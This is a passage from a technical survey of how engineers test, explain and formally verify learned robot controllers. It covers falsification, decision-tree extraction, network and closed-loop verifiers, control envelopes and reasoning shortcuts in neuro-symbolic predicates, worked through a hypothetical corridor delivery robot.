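Ordinary test drives rarely reach the situations in which a mistake would hurt someone. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial truck in simulation. A car cut in front of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. There were no collisions in 2,000 runs, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

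The researchers then used two methods to search for noise that would make the vehicles collide. The first used reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose the noise, rewarding it for causing collisions with noise that was as likely as possible. After 1,000 training runs, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs, mostly by repeating one pattern. The second repeatedly trained a generator on the noise patterns that had brought the vehicles closest together. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its noise was more varied and much more likely to occur. The truck could have braked in time in five of the nine. Neither collision rate measures how often the truck would crash on a road, because both methods chose the noise to cause collisions.

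This kind of search, called falsification, looks for a starting situation from which the system breaks a rule. Manganaris and colleagues note that it is easier than a proof and needs fewer assumptions about the network. One such situation is enough to show a fault, but the system may still be unsafe if the search finds none.

The engineer can search for dangerous disagreements between an extracted tree and the network. If the corridor robot's controller has only three inputs, a simple grid is enough. A grid of 26 distances from 0.5 to 3 m, 11 robot speeds and three walking speeds has 858 combinations, and a computer can run both the tree and the network on all of them in seconds. The engineer then simulates every combination in which only one of the two brakes, once with the tree driving and once with the network. Extra tests belong near the thresholds, where a small change decides the outcome.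 *ROBOGATE* (2026) automates this step for robot controllers by sampling most heavily around the boundary between success and failure. A grid is impossible for a network with hundreds of laser readings as input, but a search program can use the robustness value of the safety rule to look for situations with ever smaller margins.

### Quality of motion

Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree got the same perfect score as its teacher. The score was one point for each step the pole stayed up, so a pole that swung back and forth could score as well as one that stood still. They therefore also measured the motion and found two problems.

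The first was chattering, the rapid switching of a command between opposite values, which came from the tree's fixed forces. The second was a limit cycle, a repeating motion that doesn't die out. It showed up in a plot of the pole's angles, which had a peak on either side of upright and none in the middle.

Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output to reduce wear on a physical machine, but they have not yet tried it. Smoothing delays the command. A delay of 0.1 s would add 10 cm to the corridor robot's stopping distance at 1 m/s, so the engineer would have to repeat the safety tests.

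The corridor robot's tree could chatter in the same way. If someone stands 1.5 m away and the scanner's readings vary by a centimetre or two, the tree may switch between 0 and 0.4 m/s up to twenty times a second. The robot might still deliver every parcel on time and keep its distance. To catch the fault, an engineer can count how often the command changes, record the peak acceleration, and check whether the robot comes to rest when it should.

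### Time and size as stand-ins for readability

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer could make. They used the time a controller takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort a person would need to work out that action by hand, and the controller's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrote every controller in plain Python that performs one operation at a time, because optimized libraries made large and small controllers look equally simple.

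Measuring readability by time and by size can lead to opposite conclusions. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 1,023 tests, but choosing an action uses only ten of them. A small network may need only a few dozen multiplications, but it uses all of them for every action. Trees therefore looked more readable than networks when Kohler and colleagues measured time, but not always when they measured size.

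Neither measure reflects what a rule means to a reader. A computer checks "s[3] < 1.5" as quickly as "distance_to_person < 1.5", and the second version counts as less readable because the name takes up more bytes. The measures also can't show whether a reader would notice that a test is missing. Kohler and colleagues report that their results agree with earlier studies of people reading models, but nobody tried to read these controllers.

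Ringer and Tokic measured the size of their pruned trees by the number of endpoints. Deleting a test whose branches both lead to the same action makes a tree smaller without changing its behaviour. Other cuts do change the behaviour, and in most tasks the reward fell slowly at first and then sharply once the tree became too small. Removing rarely visited nodes while checking the reward worked better in most tasks than limiting the tree's depth.

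Such a check can mislead in two ways. The reward varies from run to run, so an engineer who picks the best of many pruned trees will tend to pick one that scored well by chance. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by running their best controllers again on 100 new episodes. The check also does not measure fidelity, so it can miss a tree that keeps its reward but matches the network less closely. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people could read their trees either, and they acknowledge that a larger tree with familiar terms may be easier to read than a smaller one.

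### What people can do with the rules

Few researchers have tested whether people can read the rules. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that described temporal-logic formulas as readable, and found none in which anyone outside the research team had tried to interpret the formulas.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people worked out what a pole-balancing controller would do in five situations. They were faster with a decision tree or a list of rules than with a network, and rated both as easier to use, even though the researchers had greatly simplified the network. The paper reports speed and ratings but not how many answers were right. In a separate landing task, converting a tree's soft tests to readable hard ones cut its score from 97.9 to −88.

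In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people with little computing experience predicted about one more action correctly from a written description than from a tree. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distilled a tree and had a language model explain, in ordinary English, the path of tests behind a single decision. Participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful as an expert's.

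However, the translation adds a new source of error. For simulated rescue robots with a short-term goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in only 8 of 20 cases when given the tree's path, compared with 15 of 20 when given recorded examples of the robot's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also found that people without technical training struggled to spot facts the model had invented.

Predicting a controller's action is easier than auditing the controller. Someone can follow the test "feature 7 above 0.3" without knowing what feature 7 is. This could happen with trees like Qian and colleagues', which take 16 unnamed inputs from an image network. A more useful study for the corridor robot would give safety engineers several trees, some with a planted fault such as a 0.9 m threshold, and count how many faults they find and how many fault-free trees they reject.

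### Explaining the network or replacing it

Researchers dispute whether approximate rules explain a network at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because nobody would need the network if the rules matched it perfectly. Rules that match the network 90% of the time are wrong 10% of the time, and a user can't tell when.

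Rudin adds that even rules that agree almost perfectly with a model may rely on different inputs. In an example from criminal justice, a model predicts new arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so rules based on race could imitate the model fairly well and wrongly suggest that it uses race. Likewise, the corridor robot's tree might predict braking from the speed when the network uses the distance. An engineer can check by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the tree and the network both respond, though the network's outputs may mean little for combinations of inputs that never occur.

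Defenders of approximate explanations reply that science also relies on simplified models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a simplification can give real understanding if its users know where it departs from the truth. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers some experimental support. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how well they predict the original model's output. It concludes that an accurate opaque model with explanations shows nearly as much as a readable model would. But its strongest theoretical result assumes independent inputs, and a robot's distance, speed and previous command are closely related.

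Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start instead. She argues that such a model is often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized quantities. That may be true of a corridor robot with three inputs, but it is not true of every robot, since the half-cheetah trees earned only 56% of their teacher's reward. Her argument is strong where a readable controller performs well enough, because the rules are then the controller itself and cannot misrepresent it.

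Much of the dispute comes from confusing the goal of explaining a network with the goal of replacing it. Zhou pointed out that extracted rules can either copy a network's mistakes or correct them. They should copy the mistakes if they are meant to explain the network, and correct them if they are meant to replace it. Bewley applies this to controllers and warns that an explanation that outperforms its network is a bad result, because it may hide the network's weaknesses.

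Rules can also run beside the network as a monitor that raises an alarm when the two disagree. At 50 decisions a second, 99% agreement would mean up to 30 alarms a minute, so the monitor might wait until a disagreement has lasted 0.2 s. By then a robot moving at 1 m/s has travelled another 20 cm. Engineers should therefore decide what the rules are for before choosing the tests:

| Use of the rules | What to measure | What matters little |
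|---|---|---|
| Explain the network | Agreement in situations the network reaches and in staged emergencies, and whether both respond to the same inputs | How well the rules drive |
| Monitor the network | False alarms, known faults caught, and time left to react | Whether the rules could complete a delivery |
| Replace the network | Deliveries, rule violations, quality of motion, behaviour in staged emergencies, and whether people can find faults in the rules | Agreement with the network |

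If the corridor robot's network brakes at 0.9 m instead of the required 1.5 m, a tree that explains the network must have a 0.9 m threshold. A tree that replaces the network should use the required 1.5 m. A monitor needs the 1.5 m threshold too, because a monitor that copied the network perfectly would always match its output and never raise an alarm.

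## Proving that rules and controllers are safe

Tests cover a limited number of situations, and even a targeted search for failures can miss some. A proof covers every situation in a stated range, including the infinitely many combinations of distance and speed that nobody could test one by one. For the corridor robot, an engineer might try to prove something about the extracted rules, about the network alone, or about the closed loop:

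| Subject of the proof | Example | Still unknown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Every path through the tree for a person closer than 1.5 m ends in speed 0 | Whether the network does the same |
| The network alone | For every distance below 1.5 m and every speed up to 1 m/s, the network's command is 0 | Whether stopping at 1.5 m is early enough |
| The closed loop | From every permitted start, the robot never moves within 0.35 m of a person | Whether the physical robot moves as the equations predict |

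### Solvers, invariants and Lyapunov functions

A solver is a program that takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that no such values exist. To prove a rule, the engineer gives the solver the opposite of the rule, such as "the distance is below 1.5 m and the commanded speed is above 0". Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, a situation in which the controller breaks the rule. If no such values exist, the rule always holds.

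A solver can't examine an endless run step by step, so proofs about long runs often use an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. "At least 0.35 m from the person" is not an invariant for the corridor robot. At 0.36 m and 1 m/s the robot satisfies it, and a moment later it doesn't. Suppose the person stands still and the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s² without any delay. A better candidate leaves room to stop:

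d ≥ 0.35 + v²/4

If a condition holds at the start and no single step can break it, it holds forever. The engineer therefore has to check only one step from every state that satisfies the condition.

A Lyapunov function is used to prove that a machine settles at a goal. Its value is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it falls until the machine gets there, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. Suppose the corridor robot approaches its charging dock at a speed of x/2, where x is the remaining distance. If V = x², its rate of change is 2x · (−x/2) = −x², which is negative everywhere except at the dock. The remaining distance therefore shrinks toward zero, wherever the robot starts.

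### A perfect player that could lose

Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high and the player slides a paddle along the bottom. The network played the full 250 steps in all 50 test games, and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it also played perfectly. But after 50 perfect games, we can only be 95% confident that a player loses less than about 6% of the time.

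To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers assumed that the ball starts in the upper half of the box and moves vertically by at least one unit per step, which gives it time to fall and come back up within 40 steps. If it always returns to the upper half, the same argument applies again, and the game never ends. They wrote 40 steps of the ball's motion and the tree's choices as one formula. Because the ball moves in straight lines and the tree only compares numbers with thresholds, the formula consists of linear inequalities connected by "and" and "or". Z3, a widely used solver, can handle such formulas.

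Z3 found a start from which the tree loses. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, so they added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked, without any change to the tree. The equivalent for the corridor robot would be stronger brakes. After each repair, Z3 proved that no losing start remained, and every check took just under five seconds.

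The original network did not lose from the starting state that defeated the tree, so copying the network had introduced a fault. Bastani and colleagues could not know whether the network lost from some other starting state, because they had proved nothing about it. Since copying might also remove a fault, a proof about approximate rules does not carry over to the network they were copied from. The designer of the toy player can run either the repaired tree or the network, but the guarantee covers only the tree.

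### What solvers could do in 2018

The same paper measured how much easier trees were to check than networks at the time. The check was for robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the controller chooses a different action. For a tree, a program calculates the nearest situation that leads to each endpoint with a different action. This took less than three seconds for each of five situations with the 769-node tree for the Atari version of Pong, and 36 to 40 seconds with the 7,967-node tree that DAgger produced.

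For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, on a network with the same seven inputs. They had trained this network separately because the tree's real teacher worked from screen images. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the situations and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. The times show that the tree was easier to check, but they don't show whether it was as robust as its teacher. A paddle that always moves up is perfectly robust, so robustness doesn't mean that the action is right.

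Their other proofs were about a pole balanced on a cart. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree would keep the pole from leaning too far while the cart moved to the right. But the proof used a linear approximation of the physics and covered only ten steps, whereas the test runs lasted 200.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the pole would come to rest upright. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it had this property, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. For the tree they had extracted from a conventional controller, a solver took 3.9 seconds to find a Lyapunov function, which proved the property for every start within 0.03 of perfect balance in all four measured quantities. This proof again used an approximation of the physics. The only method the researchers knew of for networks was an exhaustive search of the states, which in ten minutes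 covered a region 10¹⁵ times smaller.

### Checking networks directly

Network verifiers have improved enormously since then. The best ones calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer, and divide the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. They work best on networks with ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the corridor robot's controller has two such units:

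speed = max(0, d − 1.5) − max(0, d − 2.5)

The robot stands still below 1.5 m, speeds up as the distance grows, and drives at 1 m/s from 2.5 m onwards. The engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 m/s for distances from 1.5 to 3.5 m. If the verifier bounds each unit separately, the first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Their difference could then be anything from −1 to 2, so the proof fails. The verifier therefore splits the range at 2.5 m, where the second unit switches on:

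```
1.5 to 2.5 m   second unit off   speed = d - 1.5               at most 1
2.5 to 3.5 m   both units on     speed = (d - 1.5) - (d - 2.5) exactly 1
```

Both cases satisfy the rule, so the proof is complete. At worst, every extra unit doubles the number of cases. Good verifiers tighten the bounds first so they only have to split on a few units.

An annual competition compares these tools on identical problems with fixed time limits. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The best-known test, ACAS Xu, uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem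 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

In the table, a tool settles a problem if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

| Problems in the 2026 competition | Number | Settled by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Turning advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 186 |
| Learned invariants for control tasks | 12 | 12 |
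| Stability of a network flying a simulated quadrotor | 80 | 80 |
| Image classifiers, chosen to include hard cases | 60 | 38 |
| Recognizing traffic signs in slightly altered images | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |

The second and third rows matter most for robots. In the second, a trained network serves as the invariant by marking the states from which the controller stays safe, and the verifier has to check it across the whole range of states. The third concerns Lyapunov functions for a neural controller, a kind of proof for which Bastani and colleagues knew no method except exhaustive search. But these networks are tiny, and the quadrotor's motion is modeled by another network that only approximates the physics. In the last row, no tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties, which is a concern for robots that rely on cameras.

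Verifiers can also be wrong. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "safe" usually has to be taken on trust. An engineer can reduce the risk by running a second, independently written tool. The organizers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every such verdict. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the robot's computer rounds numbers, so a result very close to a threshold may not hold on the robot.

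### Following the loop through time

Proving that the network commands a stop at 1.5 m doesn't prove that the robot stops in time. To check that, a closed-loop verifier computes reachable sets. It takes all permitted starting states, bounds the network's commands for them, calculates a region that contains every state the robot could reach by the next command, and repeats the process from that region. Each region is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. After many steps, the region may be so large that it includes a collision that could never happen.

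Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 simulated systems. Five of them give a sense of the range:

| Simulated system | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following one that brakes suddenly | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Robot driving around an obstacle | 6 s | Two tools succeeded with an ordinary network, all four with one trained to be robust |
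| Quadrotor rising to a set height | 5 s | Two tools succeeded, one in 33 seconds and one in 58 minutes |
| Cart balancing a pole | 10 s | One tool succeeded, for a smaller range of starts |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No tool succeeded for the full range of starts |

The organizers reused all 12 systems because several were still unsolved. None of the networks had more than five hidden layers or a thousand units. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in the previous round, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers, although one tool had become much faster. Progress has therefore been slower on these systems than on networks alone.

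The way a network is trained can make it much faster to verify. Of the obstacle-avoiding robot's two networks, one was trained on single states, as is usual, and the other on whole sets of neighbouring states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first network safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second. An engineer who intends to verify a controller should therefore consider verification when choosing how to train it.

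The result of verification can also depend on how the model treats timing. Three tools proved that a network would swing a pendulum into the required range in time, assuming that it issued a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a starting state from which the same network gets the pendulum there too late. For a physical robot, the engineer has to find out how often commands reach the motors and verify the controller with that timing.

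### Converting a network into an identical tree

VIPER's tree only approximated the network. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert a network into a tree that chooses the same action for every input. A proof about this tree also holds for the network, so the robot can keep running the network.

The conversion works for ReLU networks that score a few actions and choose the highest. Suppose a network for the corridor robot has a single hidden unit, h = max(0, d − 1.5). It gives "drive" a score of h and "stop" a constant score of 0.5. The unit is either off or on, which gives the first test in the tree. In each branch the scores are then simple linear formulas, and comparing them gives the next test:

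```
d - 1.5 above 0?
  no  -> stop            (h is 0, and 0.5 is higher)
  yes -> d - 1.5 above 0.5?
           yes -> drive
           no  -> stop
```

The tree shows that the robot starts driving at 2 m, which isn't obvious from the network's constants. For a network with more units, the program adds a test for each unit that could be either on or off at that point in the tree. Before adding a test, it checks whether any input could reach each branch, and it leaves out the branches that no input could reach.

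Chang and colleagues call the result a soft decision tree because each test passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped function. The tree still follows exactly one path, going left or right at each test depending on whether the value exceeds 0.5. In larger trees each test may combine all the inputs, so the trees are easier for a solver to process but may not be easier for a person to read.

The researchers tested the conversion on two standard simulated tasks. For a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, checking the tree with step-by-step reachable sets was up to 21 times faster than checking the network. For a pole on a cart, it was up to twice as fast. Every conversion took less than a minute. When they instead wrote the car's whole run as one formula, checking even a network with a single hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) for runs of more than 38 steps.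 Checking the equivalent tree, which had three endpoints, reached the same time limit for runs of more than 64 steps. For the pole, checking failed for every controller beyond ten steps. The researchers used their own solver, so it is unclear how much the conversion would help today's best verifiers.

The cost is the size of the tree. Chang and colleagues proved an upper limit that grows with the width of each hidden layer raised to the power of the number of inputs. If a network has two hidden layers and the designer doubles the width of both, the limit rises by these factors:

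```
hill-climbing car   2 inputs   2² × 2² = 16
corridor robot      3 inputs   2³ × 2³ = 64
pole on a cart      4 inputs   2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256
```

The actual trees can be much smaller than the limit. Still, exact conversion looks realistic for a corridor robot with three inputs but hopeless for one with several hundred laser readings.

### Keeping a network inside a proved envelope

The closed-loop proofs in the 2026 competition covered at most 40 seconds. At twenty commands a second, the corridor robot makes 576,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, far too many to follow step by step. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) avoid the time limit in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* by dividing the proof into two parts. They prove that a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, is safe forever, and then that the network always chooses a permitted action.

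An envelope for the corridor robot could have two rules, if the person again stands still and the brakes act at once:

```
brake hard:           always permitted
keep current speed:   permitted if d is at least 0.35 + 0.05v + v²/4
```

The term 0.05v is the distance the robot covers before its next command, 0.05 seconds later. After that step it still satisfies the invariant d ≥ 0.35 + v²/4, so it has room to brake. Braking also preserves the invariant, because d and v²/4 shrink at the same rate. Any controller that follows these two rules is therefore safe for as long as it runs.

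Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for statements of this kind. It can describe programs that combine separate decisions with continuous motion, including motion whose equations have no exact solution. A safety claim for the corridor robot has roughly this form:

```
start -> [ (choose a permitted action ; move for up to 0.05 s)* ] d >= 0.35
```

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean that the condition after them holds however the choices turn out. An engineer can prove such a claim with KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof and automates some steps. Experts have already proved envelopes safe for several real systems, including one for avoiding aircraft collisions, so the engineer may be able to reuse one of their proofs.

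A tool called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that determines whether the envelope permits a given command in a given situation. Teuber and colleagues use a network verifier to prove in advance that the network satisfies this formula in every state covered by the invariant, rather than having a filter check it at every step while the robot runs. For the corridor robot, the verifier would look for a state where the robot still has room to stop but the network maintains the robot's speed when the envelope doesn't permit it. At 1 m/s, it would search distances from 0.60 m up to 0.65 m. If the verifier shows that no such state exists at any speed, the envelope's guarantee, which has no time limit, also applies to the network, even though the proof checks only one step from each state.

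The v² makes the condition nonlinear, and off-the-shelf verifiers accepted only linear conditions when the paper appeared. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program, Mosaic, that divides the problem into linear pieces, has an ordinary verifier solve them, and checks possible counterexamples exactly. Off-the-shelf tools have since begun to handle nonlinear conditions. The 2026 network competition introduced a problem format that allows them, and the winning tool settled all 50 problems in a nonlinear test on adaptive cruise control.

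With their method, Teuber and colleagues proved that neural networks for vertical collision avoidance in aircraft were safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others the networks were unsafe, and the program listed every region of states where they left the envelope. An engineer can retrain the network on those regions or have a simpler controller take over in them.

A network can leave the envelope and still be safe. If the envelope's designer assumed weak brakes, the proof will fail for a network that brakes later, even though that network may be safe on a robot with better brakes. The engineer then has to prove that a wider envelope is safe or accept a more cautious network. But if the designer assumed that people stand still, the proof will succeed even for a robot that hits anyone who walks towards it.

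### Proofs written by AI

Proving software correct used to take so much expert labour that few companies attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make verification much cheaper and bring it into ordinary software development.

Kleppmann argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. A model may invent a step that doesn't follow, but a small, trustworthy checking program rejects the proof and the model has to try again, so people don't need to trust the model's reasoning. The same approach could help engineers write the envelope proofs for a robot and verify the ordinary code that passes a network's commands to the motors.

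AI now writes verifiers too. A two-person team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 network competition. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it. Unlike a machine-checked proof, a "safe" verdict from such a tool depends on the tool's own code being correct.

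Even a correct proof applies only to the robot its equations describe. If a wet floor halves the corridor robot's braking rate, and the robot starts to brake from 1 m/s when it is 0.60 m from the person, as the invariant allows, it stops 0.10 m away instead of 0.35 m. The proof checker can't detect this error because the proof assumes the braking rate.

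## Linking the terms of a rule to sensor readings

A simulator stores every person's position, so it can calculate whether someone is near the robot with a simple subtraction. A physical robot has only camera pixels, laser ranges and perhaps the force on a bumper, from which its software must infer whether a person is there. Grounding is therefore easy to overlook until the controller runs on hardware. Many of the results above avoided the problem because the software read object positions from a game's memory or people labelled the test scenes by hand.

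When a predicate has the wrong value, a correct rule gives the wrong action, and later checks that use the same predicate don't catch the error. If the corridor robot's camera network misclassifies a person in a grey coat as a pillar, a safety filter that relies on the same network also allows full speed. A proof that the robot stops whenever "near" is true still holds, but it doesn't prevent a collision with the person, because "near" is false in this case.

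### Evidence from more than one sensor

One sensor often can't determine whether a predicate is true. A laser reading of 1.4 m may come from a person, a bin or a glass door. *ECoMEM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a robot arm. A camera shows where the cup is but not whether the gripper is holding it. The gripper's sensors show that it has closed, but they can't identify the object. The system tracks the cup in the camera image and uses the camera's calibration to work out where the gripper appears in the same image. It can then combine the two kinds of evidence for "holding the cup".

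The system also remembers predicates. It records a state only after evidence accumulates, and it doesn't count a missed detection as evidence against that state, so a hidden object keeps its last known location. With this memory, a vision-language-action model succeeded in 68 of 79 trials on physical robots, compared with 5 of 58 for π0.5 without memory. The tasks required memory, so the gap is better evidence of the value of remembering than of the accuracy of any one predicate.

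A stopping rule needs different settings. A hidden cup usually stays where it was, but a person can walk 1.6 m in a second. Waiting for three matching readings would also delay the corridor robot by 0.1 s. The robot should set "near" to true at the first plausible detection, and back to false only after several readings show empty floor.

### NEUPRO: training detectors through the rules

Labelling every predicate for every object in thousands of images takes a lot of work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) label the outcome of each rule instead. Their method, NEUPRO, trains only the network that detects the predicates. Experts write the rules, which stay fixed during training because Ye and colleagues hold that the responsible institution must decide what counts as safe.

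An existing object detector called Grounding DINO first finds the relevant objects in a camera image. A small network then gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1, and soft logic combines the values into a verdict. Suppose the rule is "holding scissors close to a person is unsafe", and an expert has labelled the image unsafe:

```
holding(robot, scissors)    0.9
close(scissors, person)     0.4
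unsafe                      0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
```

The verdict is too low, so training raises both values. It adjusts "close" more than twice as strongly because "close" has the lower value, and a small increase there reduces the error more. Over many images and rules, the network learns predicates that nobody labelled individually. Their values can also explain a verdict, for example that the gripper is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person.

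The researchers built a dataset called REASON from images of a real robot. It has seven tasks, which include judging whether the robot is holding something unsafe above a laptop or pointing an object at a person. They compared NEUPRO with ordinary image classifiers, each trained for one task, and with two general vision-language models:

| Method | Accuracy on single tasks | Accuracy on all tasks together |
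|---|---|---|
| NEUPRO | 92% to 100% | 92% |
| Separate classifier for each task | 79% to 98% | Not applicable |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 39% to 80% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 with the rules in its prompt | 39% to 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-VL2, 4 billion parameters | 21% to 53% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 with the rules in its prompt | 30% to 54% | 48% |

The separate classifiers are a fairer comparison for NEUPRO than the vision-language models, because they trained on the same kind of images. NEUPRO was much better at judging whether objects were near each other (99% against 79%) but no better on the cabinet task. The vision-language models had no such training and are small by current standards, so the table doesn't show what the best general models could do.

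In another test, holding a cup above a laptop counted as unsafe and holding a towel there counted as safe. Qwen3.5 was right about soft objects 96% of the time but never about hard ones, because it called nearly everything safe. An average over both kinds of object can hide this dangerous pattern. With the rules in its prompt, Qwen3.5 still caught only 36% of the hard objects. NEUPRO got both kinds right every time, using a stored list of which objects are hard.

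The evidence for the individual predicates is weak. Ye and colleagues tested eight of them on only five images each, and a detector that is wrong almost half the time could still get all five right. The system also uses a single still image from one viewpoint, so it can't detect whether the scissors are moving towards the person. If Grounding DINO misses the scissors, no predicate about them exists and the rule can't fire. All these figures measure recognition, not whether a robot that used the predicates would stop in time.

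### Reasoning shortcuts

Labelling only the outcome of a whole rule allows a less obvious fault. Suppose the corridor robot must stop if a person or a closed swing door is ahead. A camera network outputs the two predicates "person" and "door", but its training images are labelled only "stop" or "go".

| What is ahead | Correct output | Output with the meanings swapped | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
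| Nothing | Neither | Neither | Go |
| A person | "person" | "door" | Stop |
| A closed door | "door" | "person" | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

The swapped network makes no mistakes in training, and more images of the same four situations wouldn't change that. Each of the three "stop" situations can produce any of the three outputs that lead to stopping, so 27 ways of assigning outputs to the four situations give the right action every time, and only one of them is the intended one.

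The swap does no harm until a rule treats the two predicates differently. Suppose an engineer later adds the rule "if a door is closed and no person is ahead, push the door open slowly". When a person stands in the corridor, the network outputs "door" but not "person", and the robot pushes the person.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the system predicts accurately and obeys its rules but its predicates have the wrong meanings. In their example, a car confuses pedestrians with red lights and still stops correctly for both. Engineers then reuse its predicates in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance drives on when people are in the road. The car's explanations are also wrong, because its log would list a red light that wasn't there as the reason for stopping.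 *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* treats swapped meanings as a separate fault from the loophole of never outputting "near".

Shortcuts also appear with real images. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), a network learned 21 predicates from scenes filmed on real roads, with labels only for the car's actions. Its F1 score was 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the predicates. Labelling the predicates as well raised their score to 60.5% but lowered the action score slightly to 68.2%, so comparing only the action scores would have favoured the network with the less accurate predicates.

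### Remedies and their limits

Labelling the predicates is the most direct remedy. For the corridor robot, people could label each image "person", "door", "both" or "neither", which leaves only the intended meaning. With 21 predicates there are about two million combinations, and a flexible network may fit the labelled ones and get others wrong. Other remedies need fewer labels:

| Remedy | What it achieves | Where it fails |
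|---|---|---|
| Train on several rules that share predicates | Networks that learned both the sum and the product of handwritten digits recognized the digits almost perfectly | Some pairs of rules still allow a shortcut, such as the sum and which digit is larger |
| Add a rule | "Red and green are never on together" helps to separate red lights from pedestrians | The training images must include the right scenes, and some tasks have no suitable extra rule |
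| Process each object separately | No network learned a shortcut when adding digits with every pair in the training data, compared with 83% to 100% otherwise | Something must first divide the image into objects, and shortcuts can return when the training data omit combinations |
| Make the network redraw the image from its predicates | The network can't merge two different things into one predicate | Two predicates can still swap meanings, and street scenes are hard to redraw |

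Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to improve recognition using only a few labels. Their network turns each image into a point and assigns it to the nearest prototype, the average of the points for one predicate's labelled examples. With one labelled image per digit, the F1 score for recognizing digits rose from 4% to 96%. On the road scenes, 126 labelled images raised the F1 score only from 8% to 16%, and results varied so much between runs that even this gain is uncertain. The method needs images of the same thing to form a cluster, which is easier for handwritten digits than for pedestrians in traffic.

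A program can also check before training whether the rules allow only one meaning for their terms. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents such a program and a second one that adds constraints until only one meaning remains. The check can become very slow for large rule sets. It analyses only the rules, so a network can still misread images even if the rules pass.

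If some ambiguity remains, engineers can at least find out which predicates it affects. One method trains five to ten networks and rewards them for learning different meanings that all fit the rules. If half of them output "person" for a person and half output "door", the average for each predicate is 0.5, so the engineer can see which predicates need labels. Marconato and colleagues report that a single network tends to be very confident even about predicates it has learned wrongly, so its confidence doesn't show which ones are ambiguous.

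NEUPRO learns from labels on rules, so it can learn shortcuts. Its separate object detector and its reuse of predicates across tasks should reduce this risk. Measuring by how much requires testing the predicates directly, with more than five images per predicate.

### Recording where each fact came from

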